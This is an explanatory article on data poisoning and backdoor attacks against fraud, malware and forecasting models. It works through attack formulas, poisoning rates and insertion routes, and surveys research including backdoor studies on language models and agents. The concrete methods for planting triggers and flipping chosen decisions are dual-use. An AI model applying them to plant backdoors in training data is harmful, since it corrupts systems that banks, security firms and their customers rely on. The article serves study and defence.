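# Poisoning the training of decision models in logistics, classification and fraud detection

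## What is a poisoned decision model, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A decision model turns facts about a case into a number, and the number into an action, using a rule that a training program worked out from past cases. Banks use such models to approve or block transfers, security companies use them to sort files into safe and malicious, and retailers use them to order stock. In a data poisoning attack, someone influences the past cases, or the process that turns them into a rule, so that the finished model makes the decisions they want. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), notes that most of the later literature concerns image classifiers. Banks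 and retailers mostly work with tabular data, meaning records in rows and columns that mix numbers and categories.

### From records to decisions

A bank that wants to stop fraudulent transfers can train a model on a table of past transfers, where each row is a training record. The columns that describe the transfer are its features: the amount, the age of the account, the hour, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. Another column holds the label, the answer the model should learn to give, which here is "fraud" or "genuine". The bank often learns the label only weeks later, when the customer has complained or enough time has passed without a complaint. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights in a neural network) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

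The trained model gives each new transfer a score, say between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the transfer more closely resembles past fraud. The bank then needs a decision threshold, the score at which the system stops a transfer instead of approving it. With a threshold of 0.80, the system stops a transfer that scores 0.93 and approves one that scores 0.79. An attacker who wants a transfer approved therefore only has to lower its score from 0.93 to 0.79, not to near zero.

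A malware filter works in much the same way. Its records are files, its features might be the file's size and the system functions it calls, and its labels often come from antivirus products. The filter quarantines a file if its score is above the threshold. In stock ordering, the label is a quantity, such as the number of crates a shop sold in a week. Predicting a category is called classification and predicting a quantity is called regression, but in both cases the action depends on a threshold. If the shop has 90 crates in stock and orders more whenever the forecast exceeds 90, pushing the forecast from 85 to 95 triggers an order, even though an error of ten crates may be normal for that model.

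Criminals and shoppers change their habits, so operators periodically retrain their models on new data. This gives an attacker more than one chance to influence a model.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning changes the model, whereas evasion changes only the input. A fraudster who splits one large transfer into six small ones to keep each score below 0.80 is practising evasion, and the bank's model does not change. The fraudster would be poisoning the model by influencing the bank's training records so that the next version gives a certain kind of transfer a low score. Evasion has to succeed again with every input, while the effects of poisoning can last, a difference that *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning contaminated training data, also stresses. Those effects may well continue until somebody retrains the model without the poisoned records.

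A newer type of model infers its task at the moment of use. The operator supplies labelled rows together with the case to decide, and the model works out the rule from those rows, without ordinary training on the task. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) studied two such systems, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. Poisoned rows have the same effect on these systems as poisoned training records have on other models, but they take effect immediately, without retraining.

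### What the attacker is after

Some poisoning attacks are meant to make a model fail in general. An attacker might label thousands of genuine transfers as fraud in the training data, so that the bank blocks honest customers until it switches the system off. NIST calls these availability attacks, because they deprive the owner of a usable model. It observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals them, so they are the less worrying kind for anyone who tests a model before using it.

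Targeted poisoning aims only at chosen cases and adds no mark to them. The attacker might want one program file to pass a malware filter, or one transfer from one account to clear. Past cases can be pictured as points on a map, with a line between the fraudulent and the genuine ones. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses a picture like this to show how poisoned records bend the line just enough to put one chosen point on the wrong side, while almost every other point stays on the correct side. The chosen cases can also be a group. NIST describes attacks on a subpopulation, such as all records that share a few feature values, which need more poisoned records as the group gets larger.

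A backdoor is a learned rule that gives the attacker's chosen output whenever an input carries a trigger. The trigger can be a single feature value, a combination of values or, in an image, a visible pattern. In an invented example for the bank, the trigger is a transfer amount that ends in 37 cents combined with a reference field of exactly eleven characters. The model would then approve any transfer with this combination, including transfers that nobody had planned during training. The attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the later inputs. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need both.

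All of these work through altered data, but an attacker with access to the model itself can alter its weights instead, which NIST calls model poisoning, and produce either a targeted attack or a backdoor. The danger is greatest where a supplier delivers a finished model, or where several organisations train one model jointly by sending changes to its weights to a central server (federated learning). *IU* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image classifiers, notes that model poisoning often requires full access to the model's internals, whereas data poisoning suits an attacker who has none. If the tampering happened in the weights, the bank will not find it even by auditing every training record.

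### What the attacker knows and controls

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the model's answers. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, for example the data but not the model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, by Cinà and colleagues, also considers whether the attacker knows in advance which cases they want the model to get wrong, which earlier work had mostly left unstated. Some attacks depend on this knowledge. A fraudster is well placed to have it because they can choose the details of their own future transfer.

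The white-box attacker is seldom realistic but is useful for measuring the worst case. An attacker with less knowledge usually trains a surrogate model that imitates the target, and designs the poison using that. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, compared eleven papers and found no attack that worked with no knowledge at all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point to a severe drop in success when targeted attacks on images rely on a surrogate. Simple backdoors require less knowledge. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, gave their attacker the training data but neither the architecture nor the parameters of the model, and the backdoors still worked almost every time. A plausible reason is that a backdoor attacker supplies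 the pattern the model learns, and so depends less on the exact position of the model's decision boundary.

Control is a separate matter from knowledge. An attacker may control:

- the features of some records, by creating or editing them;
- the labels, by deciding or corrupting the answers;
- the training process, meaning the code, the settings or the weights.

Many attackers can control a record's features but not its label. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, but antivirus products decide its label. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned record keeps its correct label. NIST considers clean-label backdoors more realistic than those with false labels, but says they typically need more poisoned records. An attacker who controls the training process is in the strongest position. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor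 poisoning, describes a customer who hires an outside trainer. That trainer can add records, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. NIST warns that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control of this kind.

### Three measures

The poisoning rate is the share of training records that are poisoned. If 50 out of 10,000 records are poisoned, the rate is 0.5%. A low rate takes less effort to achieve and is harder to notice. The lowest rate that still works depends on the attack and the model.

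The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen or triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. If 40 fraudulent transfers carry the trigger and the model approves 38, the rate is 95%. The rate is informative only for inputs that would otherwise get the opposite decision, because the model would approve a genuine transfer even without the trigger. Nassiri and colleagues therefore counted only triggered malicious records. A targeted attack on a single case has only one input to count, so researchers repeat the training. Xu and colleagues trained each poisoned image classifier eight times from different random starting points and recorded how often the attack succeeded.

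Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that the attacker has not altered. It has to be compared with the accuracy of the same model trained without poisoned data. On a loan dataset used by Pleiter and colleagues, the unpoisoned models reached only 66 or 67%, so a backdoored model with 66% would have looked normal.

The attacker wants both a high success rate and high clean accuracy. In the arrangement Gu and colleagues describe, the customer accepts the model only if it reaches an agreed minimum accuracy on the customer's own held-back data, so a backdoored model that falls short goes back to the trainer. Accuracy still matters after delivery, because an operator who sees it fall will investigate or retrain. The success rate matters because every triggered transfer that the bank blocks is a failed fraud that somebody may investigate.

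Nassiri and colleagues found that a backdoor can be highly effective yet barely change a model's accuracy on clean data. They gave each model 2,000 labelled records of network traffic, some benign and some from attacks. With 10 of those records poisoned, TabPFN-2.5 classified attack traffic containing the trigger as benign 95.9% of the time, and TabICL did so 99.7% of the time. Merely flipping labels from malicious to benign did not give an attacker this control. At a rate of 5%, flipping left clean accuracy above 99% in both models, and at 20% it lowered TabICL's to about 88% while TabPFN-2.5's stayed near 99%. However, the trigger in the main backdoor result set the chosen features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple check for odd values would probably catch.

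A success rate is itself an average and can hide large differences between attacks. Xu and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on 100 pictures of aeroplanes, with 1% of the training set poisoned, and the mean success rate was about 79%. Roughly 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than four trials out of ten. An attacker who needs one particular case to go through may therefore have much better or worse odds than the average.

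### Why a good average says little about the attacker's cases

Before using a model, its owner normally sets aside part of the data as a test set, trains the model on the rest, and measures its accuracy on the test set. If the accuracy is good, the owner assumes that the model will do as well on future cases. This assumption is reasonable for cases that resemble the test set, but the attacker's cases are rare or absent there.

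Suppose that a share *q* of all cases belongs to the attacker, that clean accuracy is *C*, and that the attack success rate is *S*. If every success is a wrong decision and every failure a right one, overall accuracy is

(1 − *q*) × *C* + *q* × (1 − *S*).

Suppose one transfer in 100,000 is the attacker's, the model is 99% accurate on all other transfers, and every attack succeeds. Overall accuracy is then 98.999%. A random test set of 10,000 transfers has about a 90% chance of containing none of the attacker's. A set of 100,000 would contain one on average, but the model would also make about 1,000 ordinary mistakes on it, and the total number of mistakes would not show which one was the attack. Measuring the share of frauds the model catches is a stricter test, but it has the same gap because the frauds in the test set are other people's.

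The same problem affects the stock forecast, which is measured by average error instead of accuracy. A retailer that forecasts 5,000 products daily for 30 days makes 150,000 forecasts. If one of them is wrong by 3,000 units, the average error rises by only 0.02 units, even though the retailer may be left with a large amount of stock it can't sell.

When *q* is large, the damage shows up in ordinary tests. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on jointly trained models in which poisoning 10% of the training data made the model misclassify an entire class 99% of the time. They note that a validation set would have exposed the attack.

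With a backdoor, *q* can be zero in all historical data, because the trigger appears only when the attacker uses it. Pleiter and colleagues built one type of trigger by setting three features to their most common values. No clean record contained all three values together, so no test set of clean records, however large, could have activated the backdoor. Testing is even less reliable if the owner draws the test set from the data the attacker tampered with. Some poisoned records then end up in the test set, and where their labels are false, the model gets credit for reproducing the attacker's answer, so a backdoored model could outscore a clean one.

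In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case in which a bank hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that shows how to adjust an application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The researchers prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone without the key who can only submit applications and compare answers cannot feasibly find even one on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Their proof concerns a dishonest trainer who controls the process, and they expect backdoors that come from poisoned records to be easier to find for an inspector who can examine the model and its training data.

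## How can a few training records change chosen decisions and leave the rest alone?

A bank may train its fraud model on millions of transfers, but the decision on any one transfer often depends on only a handful of them. An attacker who can add records close to the targeted transfer can outnumber that handful. The attacker can also give the poisoned records a feature value that clean records lack, so that the model learns a separate rule for that value. Both methods leave most other decisions unchanged.

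### Outnumbering the honest records

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the account is less than 30 days old. Each series of answers ends in a leaf, whose score is the share of fraud among the training records that ended up there. Suppose one leaf holds *f* = 14 frauds and *l* = 6 legitimate transfers, so its score is 14/20, or 0.7. The bank blocks every transfer in a leaf that scores at least the decision threshold *τ*, which is 0.5 here.

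Now an attacker adds *n* records that lead to the same leaf and carry the label "legitimate". The score falls to *f*/(*f* + *l* + *n*), which is below the threshold when

*n* > *f*/*τ* − *f* − *l*.

The right-hand side for this leaf is 14/0.5 − 14 − 6 = 8. Eight poisoned records lower the score to exactly 50%, and the bank still blocks the transfers. A ninth lowers it to 14/29, or 48.3%, so the bank approves every transfer in the leaf, including the attacker's.

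The other leaves contain none of the nine records, so their scores stay the same. Suppose 20 of 100,000 test transfers fall in the poisoned leaf, in the same mix of 14 frauds and 6 legitimate transfers. Before the attack, the model wrongly blocks the 6 legitimate transfers. Afterwards, it wrongly approves the 14 frauds. This adds eight errors and lowers overall accuracy by 0.008 percentage points. For a model with 99% accuracy, the number of errors typically varies by about 30 between random test sets of this size.

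The same formula shows which cases are easy to attack. If *p* is the leaf's fraud share before the attack, the attacker needs more than (*f* + *l*) × (*p*/*τ* − 1) records. The attacker therefore needs more records when the leaf holds more honest records or its score is further above the threshold. A leaf with 140 frauds and 60 legitimate transfers has the same score as the first one but takes 81 poisoned records to flip, while a leaf with two frauds and one legitimate transfer takes only two. A fraudster would do best to pick an unusual kind of transfer that scores only slightly above the threshold.

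This calculation assumes that the tree's questions stay the same, but the training program chooses them again at every retraining. If the nine records differ from the 14 frauds in some feature, the program may find a question that separates the two groups. The frauds would then stay in a leaf of their own, and the bank would keep blocking transfers like them. To prevent this, the attacker has to make the poisoned records resemble the planned transfer in every feature the model uses.

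A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees, but similar counting applies. XGBoost gives each leaf a value proportional to the sum of its records' errors, where an error is the label (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) minus the current prediction. If the first tree starts from a prediction of 0.5 for every record, the errors in the example leaf add up to 14 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 = 4, so the leaf raises the fraud score. Nine poisoned records contribute −4.5 and bring the sum to −0.5, so the leaf now lowers the score. Later trees start from updated predictions and form different leaves, so the number needed for the finished model can be higher or lower than nine.

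In models that aren't tree-based, the cases closest to the decision boundary are the easiest to move to another class. In controlled experiments reported in *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), five to ten poisoned records near the boundary were enough to move all the points in that zone to the attacker's class with a probability above 95%. According to the same paper, most backdoor attacks need a poisoning rate of at least 1% to work reliably.

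### A feature value that honest records lack

Honest records in the same leaf work against the attacker, and there are more of them as the bank collects more data. A backdoor avoids most of this resistance. The clearest case is logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With a trigger, the sum is

*s* = *w*·*x* + *v* × *t*.

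Here *x* is the list of ordinary features (including a constant 1, whose weight sets the baseline), and *w* is the list of their weights. The model computes *w*·*x* by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the products. *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and *v* is the trigger's weight. The fraud probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

Training looks for the weights that minimise the total loss, a measure of how badly the probabilities fit the labels, plus a penalty of *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty discourages large weights, and *λ* sets its strength. At the minimum, a small change in *v* no longer reduces this total, which gives the condition

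(sum over all records of (*p* − *y*) × *t*) + 2*λv* = 0,

where *y* is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. Every clean record has *t* = 0 and drops out of the sum. If the attacker adds *k* poisoned records that carry the trigger and the label "legitimate", then

*v* = −(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ)/(2*λ*),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the probabilities that the trained model assigns to the poisoned records. The weight *v* is negative, so the trigger lowers the fraud score. A clean transfer has *t* = 0, and *v* adds nothing to its score however large it becomes.

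The attack can work with only a few poisoned records. Suppose the bank blocks at 0.80 and the planned fraud scores 0.93, which corresponds to *s* = 2.59. To get below the threshold, *s* has to fall below 1.39, so *v* has to be below −1.20. Assume that *λ* is 1, that the poisoned records copy the planned fraud's ordinary features and, for now, that *w* does not change. Under these assumptions, three poisoned records bring the score down almost exactly to the threshold and a fourth lowers it to about 0.75, regardless of the number of clean records.

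The ordinary weights *w* do change a little, because the poisoned records look like fraud but carry the label "legitimate", which pulls *w* towards approval. This pull weakens as *v* becomes more negative, because the trigger then accounts for the false labels and leaves less error for the other weights to correct. In the example, the four records together exert about the same pull on *w* as three fraud-like records that the model gets completely wrong. Among 100,000 honest records, the effect on *w* is usually very small.

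If the attacker can set the trigger to any number, even fewer records may be enough. Let *t* equal *r* instead of 1. A poisoned record then pulls *v* *r* times as hard during training, and the trigger also multiplies *v* by *r* when the model is used, so the effect grows with *r*². One record with *r* = 1.8 can do slightly more than three records with *r* = 1. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, for linear classifiers, a single record along a randomly drawn direction can install a backdoor with high probability if the attacker makes the record strong enough. It also gives a guarantee for clean inputs. However, an extreme value, like the trigger Nassiri and colleagues used, is easy to spot.

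More poisoned records and a stronger trigger do not always make the attack more effective, though. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a linear model trained with squared loss and the same kind of penalty on large weights. Raising the share of poisoned records can strengthen the model's response to a weak trigger but reduce its response to a strong one. It also makes the model learn the genuine pattern in the data less well, so decisions on clean records are only approximately preserved and get worse as the share rises.

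The derivation treats the trigger as a separate column, but real triggers are often combinations of existing features, such as an amount ending in 37 cents together with a reference of eleven characters. A plain linear model cannot represent such a combination without an added column for it. A tree can, by splitting first on the cents and then on the length of the reference. If training selects these splits, the poisoned records end up in their own leaf, with a fraud share of zero. By default, LightGBM requires at least 20 training records in each leaf, so a smaller number of poisoned records would have to share a leaf with unpoisoned ones.

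### Searching for the most damaging records

So far the attacker has chosen the poisoned records by reasoning about one leaf or one weight. With a more complicated model it is harder to predict what a record will do, and researchers treat the choice as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The attacker chooses the data, and the bank then trains on them:

choose *D*ₚ to minimise *A*(*θ̂*), where *θ̂* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*θ*; *D* and *D*ₚ) + *λR*(*θ*).

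Here *D* is the set of clean records, *D*ₚ is the set of poisoned ones, and *θ* stands for all the model's parameters. *L* is the total loss over the records listed after the semicolon. *R* is the penalty on large parameters, with strength *λ*, and *θ̂* is the model the bank ends up with. *A* is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attacker's goal is met.

For targeted poisoning, a natural choice is

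*A*(*θ̂*) = *ℓ*(*θ̂*; *x*₀, legitimate) + *μL*(*θ̂*; *D*),

where *ℓ* is the loss on a single record and *x*₀ is the transfer that the attacker wants the bank to approve. The first term is small when the model considers that transfer legitimate. The second is small when the model still fits the clean data, and *μ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to this. The attacker also faces limits on *D*ₚ, such as how many records they can insert and which values are possible.

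*A* depends on the poisoned records only through training. To find out how *A* changes if one poisoned amount rises from 200 to 210, the attacker has to retrain the model or estimate the result of retraining. Many attacks estimate which small change to a record would help most, make that change and repeat. These attacks can stop at a set of records that no small change improves, even though a very different set would work much better.

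For logistic regression, the inner problem is easier. Because of the penalty, there is exactly one best *θ*, the point where the condition used above to find *v* holds for every weight. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, replaced the inner problem with that condition, which left a single optimisation problem. They then rewrote it so that its only difficult parts are products of two variables, each with a known range. Standard software can enclose such products between straight-line limits and calculate an upper limit on the damage from the best possible attack.

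Their attacker tries to maximise the model's loss on all the clean training data, a simpler goal than getting one transfer approved. This makes it an availability attack. The attacker chooses the features of the poisoned records, but their labels are fixed. The researchers tested the attack on eight datasets of 214 to 4,601 records, trained on 30% of each, and added poisoned records equal to between 5 and 20% of the clean training set. With 5% added, average accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on a dataset of tumour biopsies, 13 points on one of banknotes and 26 points on one of spam. Finding an attack took less than a second on most of the datasets.

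On the spam data, adding more poisoned records kept raising the loss on clean data but did not lower accuracy any further. The extra records changed the model's scores but changed few additional decisions. An attacker who wants to change a decision succeeds only if the score crosses the threshold.

Moreira Costa and colleagues also tested whether these attacks were the worst possible, but none of their 128 one-hour runs could prove it. With the new formulation, the calculated upper limit on the damage was 4 to 78% above the damage from the best attack found. With the direct formulation, the difference reached 227%. The worst case can therefore be hard to establish even for a simple model with a few hundred training records, and a failed attack in an experiment does not rule out a better one.

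### Steering the model to a chosen target

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, split the attacker's task into two steps. The attacker first chooses a target model, for example one that agrees with the clean model almost everywhere but approves a certain group of transfers, and then looks for records that lead training to that target. The method applies to convex models, in which every minimum of the loss is as low as any other, so training can't get stuck in a worse one. These include logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a wide margin.

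The attack adds one record at a time:

1. Train a model *θ* on the clean records and the poisoned records added so far.
2. Among all possible records (*x*, *y*), find the one for which *ℓ*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) − *ℓ*(*φ*; *x*, *y*) is largest, where *φ* is the target model.
3. Add this record to the training set and return to the first step.

In the second step, the attacker looks for a record that the current model gets badly wrong and the target model gets right. Training on this record moves the current model closer to the target. The attacker can stop once the current model does almost as well as the target, within a small margin *ε*, on every possible record, clean or poisoned.

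Suya and colleagues prove that the attack gets this close if the target is a model that training could produce from some set of data. In their set-up, training minimises the average loss plus a penalty of strength *C*. This amounts to giving each record the loss *j*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) = *ℓ*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) + *CR*(*θ*) and minimising the sum. Let *J*(*θ*) be that sum over the clean records and *θ*₀ the model trained on clean data alone. Within *T* steps, the attack produces a model whose distance from the target is at most

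*ε* = (*α*(*T*) + *J*(*φ*) − *J*(*θ*₀))/(*γT*).

The term *J*(*φ*) − *J*(*θ*₀) measures how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does. The constant *γ* is positive and depends on the target and the training set-up. The term *α*(*T*) bounds the extra loss that builds up because the attack proceeds step by step, and under the paper's conditions it grows only as fast as the logarithm of *T*. The distance therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *T*)/*T*. (The abstract gives a slower rate, one over the square root of the number of poisoned records, and the formula in the main text leaves out the penalty that the proof includes.)

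A target that fits the clean data well is therefore easier to reach. An attacker who wants to change only a few decisions has two reasons to leave the others alone, because every additional error on clean data makes the attack harder to carry out and easier to detect.

The paper also proves a minimum. To reach the target *φ* exactly, the attacker needs at least

(*J*(*φ*) − *J*(*θ*)) / (the largest possible value of *j*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) − *j*(*φ*; *x*, *y*))

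poisoned records, and this holds for every rival model *θ*, so the highest of these values counts. The numerator is the rival's advantage on the clean data. The denominator is the most that one poisoned record can do to reduce that advantage. With fewer records the rival would still have the lower total loss, and training would not choose the target. The leaf in the first example follows the same logic. Approving its transfers causes 14 errors on clean records and blocking them causes 6, so blocking has an advantage of 8, and each poisoned record reduces it by 1.

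Suya and colleagues tested the attack on Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used 15,682 clean training records, divided people into 20 groups by similarity and picked three groups of low earners whom the clean model classified without error. The attacker wanted the model to classify them as high earners. Against an SVM, 1,866 poisoned records cut accuracy on one group from 100% to 0.5%. The calculated minimum needed to produce the same model was about 1,667 poisoned records, so the attack was close to the most efficient possible.

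Those 1,866 records made up about 10.6% of the poisoned training set, far more than nine records in one leaf. A linear model has one boundary for everybody, so moving it past a whole group means outweighing all the honest records that hold it in place. The first fifth of the poison had almost no effect, leaving accuracy on the group at 98.4%. Accuracy fell to 51.6% with two-fifths of the poison and 2.7% with four-fifths. The minimum applies only to reaching that particular model, and another model that misclassifies the same people might take fewer poisoned records to reach. The experiment also favoured the attacker, who knew all the training data and could add any record with any label, while the model's owner used no defence.

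### Does the number or the share of poisoned records matter?

If the bank in the leaf example collects ten times as much data, the number of poisoned records an attacker needs depends on where the new data fall. If the leaf grows from 20 honest records to 200 in the same mix, the attacker needs 81 poisoned records instead of nine, which is roughly the same share. If the new transfers all fall outside the leaf, nine are still enough.

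For the linear backdoor, the number of poisoned records an attacker needs depends on whether the training program minimises the total or the average loss, assuming a fixed penalty. With the total loss, as in the derivation above, four poisoned records produce the same *v* whether the bank has 10,000 clean records or a million. With the average loss, each poisoned record has less influence as the dataset grows, so the attacker has to keep the poisoned share constant. Moreira Costa and colleagues use the total loss and point out that their penalty gets weaker relative to the average loss as records are added. Suya and colleagues use the average loss.

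The largest test of the question is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. It concerns language models, which learn to predict the next token, a short piece of text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times from different random starting points.

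Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

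The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet attacking them took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

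Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned the language switch with a success rate above 80% after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely rises as the dataset grows. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

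*SilentCall* (2026), a later study of backdoors that make AI agents secretly call software tools, supports the finding but gives a different number. In 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, so the required number can vary with the behaviour and model. In this experiment, the share of poisoned data affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden, because the clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger. An attacker who added more poisoned examples than there were clean ones risked exposing the backdoor.

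The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. In one fine-tuning test by Souly and colleagues, it rose from 20 to 90 when they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Putting many poisoned examples into the same step made each of them less effective, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and in some fine-tuning tests it almost eliminated them. The study covered only a few simple behaviours and did not establish whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the full process that turns a language model into a product.

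### Why tabular models may behave differently

These results don't show that 250 records would be enough, or necessary, to poison a bank's fraud model. One reason for doubt is that the language-model experiments used trigger phrases that hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so additional clean text did not contradict the backdoor. A value in a table is more likely to occur by chance. If one transfer in 100 happens to end in 37 cents, a training set with 1,000 frauds contains about ten frauds with that ending, and a set with 10,000 contains about 100. These frauds teach the model that such transfers can be fraudulent, so the attacker needs more poisoned records to outnumber them as the data grow. A combination that never occurs in clean records, like the one Pleiter and colleagues built from three common values, avoids this problem.

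The same objection is stronger for targeted poisoning, because the poisoned records compete directly with honest records of similar cases, which usually become more numerous as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their result provides little evidence about attacks meant to change the decision on an unmarked transfer.

Trees also learn differently from language models. A language model updates its weights after each small batch of text, so every batch that contains poison can affect the model. A typical tree-building program compares totals over all the records before it chooses a split, so the order of the records normally makes no difference, and the program may never split on a feature that would separate only a tiny group. The number of records an attacker needs can also depend on the program's settings. If the operator requires at least 20 records in each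 leaf, the attacker's target is fixed, but if the operator requires 0.1% of all records, the target grows with the dataset.

In the main experiment, the models and the datasets grew together. Larger language models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra clean text. That offset may not occur at a bank, which may well collect more data but keep a model of the same size. Model size can't explain the whole result, because the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned a single model on a hundred times as much data. But fine-tuning started from a model that had already learned a great deal from earlier text, unlike a fraud model trained from scratch on a table.

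The tabular backdoor results described so far also do not establish whether the number of poisoned records or their share of the training data matters more. Nassiri and colleagues poisoned 10 of 2,000 records, or 0.5%, and that result alone cannot separate the two explanations. An experimenter would have to keep the ten poisoned records and increase the total number of records.

Because fraud is rare, banks often change the mix of records before training, for example by keeping every fraud but only one in ten legitimate transfers. Poisoned records labelled "legitimate" go through the same selection. If the leaf has 14 frauds and 6 legitimate transfers after selection, nine poisoned records must also remain, and the attacker has to insert about 90 for nine to remain on average.

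## How does poison reach a training pipeline, and has it happened outside the laboratory?

An attacker who has worked out which records would change a decision still has to get them into the training data, with the labels the attack needs, before the next retraining. How hard this is depends on where the operator gets its data and models. Attackers have tampered with training data outside the laboratory, but many of the cases people cite are researchers' demonstrations or scenarios without a known victim. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and labels each case an incident or an exercise.

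### Ordinary customer activity

Customers create most of a bank's training data by using their accounts. A fraudster with an account chooses the amount, time and recipient of each transfer. They can't label the transfer themselves, but if they also control the receiving account, nobody complains and the bank eventually records the transfer as genuine. Similarly, a competitor could place and cancel orders with a retailer that counts cancelled orders as demand.

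The fraudster has to open accounts that pass identity checks, move real money between them and wait weeks for the labels. They usually don't know when the bank will retrain or which records it will keep, so they may have to make many more transfers than must end up in the training data. They lose only the fees, though, because the money moves between their own accounts.

The best-known attack by this route was on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Users of the message board 4chan organised a flood of abusive messages, Tay began to write similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Microsoft acknowledged the attack, but *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) notes that the company never disclosed the technical weakness behind it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from changes to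 the model itself. Unlike a fraudster, who would want to hide the result, the attackers wanted everyone to see it.

### Reports and feedback buttons

A "not spam" button gives an attacker direct control of a label. A spammer can send messages to their own accounts and mark those messages as wanted, supplying both the features and the label. A bank gives fraudsters a similar opportunity when it asks a customer to confirm a suspicious payment, because a fraudster who has taken over the customer's phone can answer "yes, that was me".

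Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, a classifier that millions of people relied on. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew the filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any of them changed what the filter let through.

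False reports can also harm a competitor by teaching a model that the competitor's honest content is abusive. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about using Google to take out a rival. He also describes a 2017 campaign in which 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. The campaign targeted the app's ranking in two app stores, and his account does not establish that any model learned from the ratings.

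The main obstacle is the number of accounts an attacker needs. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to users who report a lot. If a filter counts at most five reports per account, an attacker needs 2,000 accounts to submit 10,000 false reports that count. Criminals can buy accounts on black markets, so such a limit makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

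### Shared, bought and scraped data

When an operator uses outside data, an attacker may be able to plant records without dealing with the operator. For example, security companies use files from VirusTotal, a platform where people upload suspicious files and many antivirus products label them.

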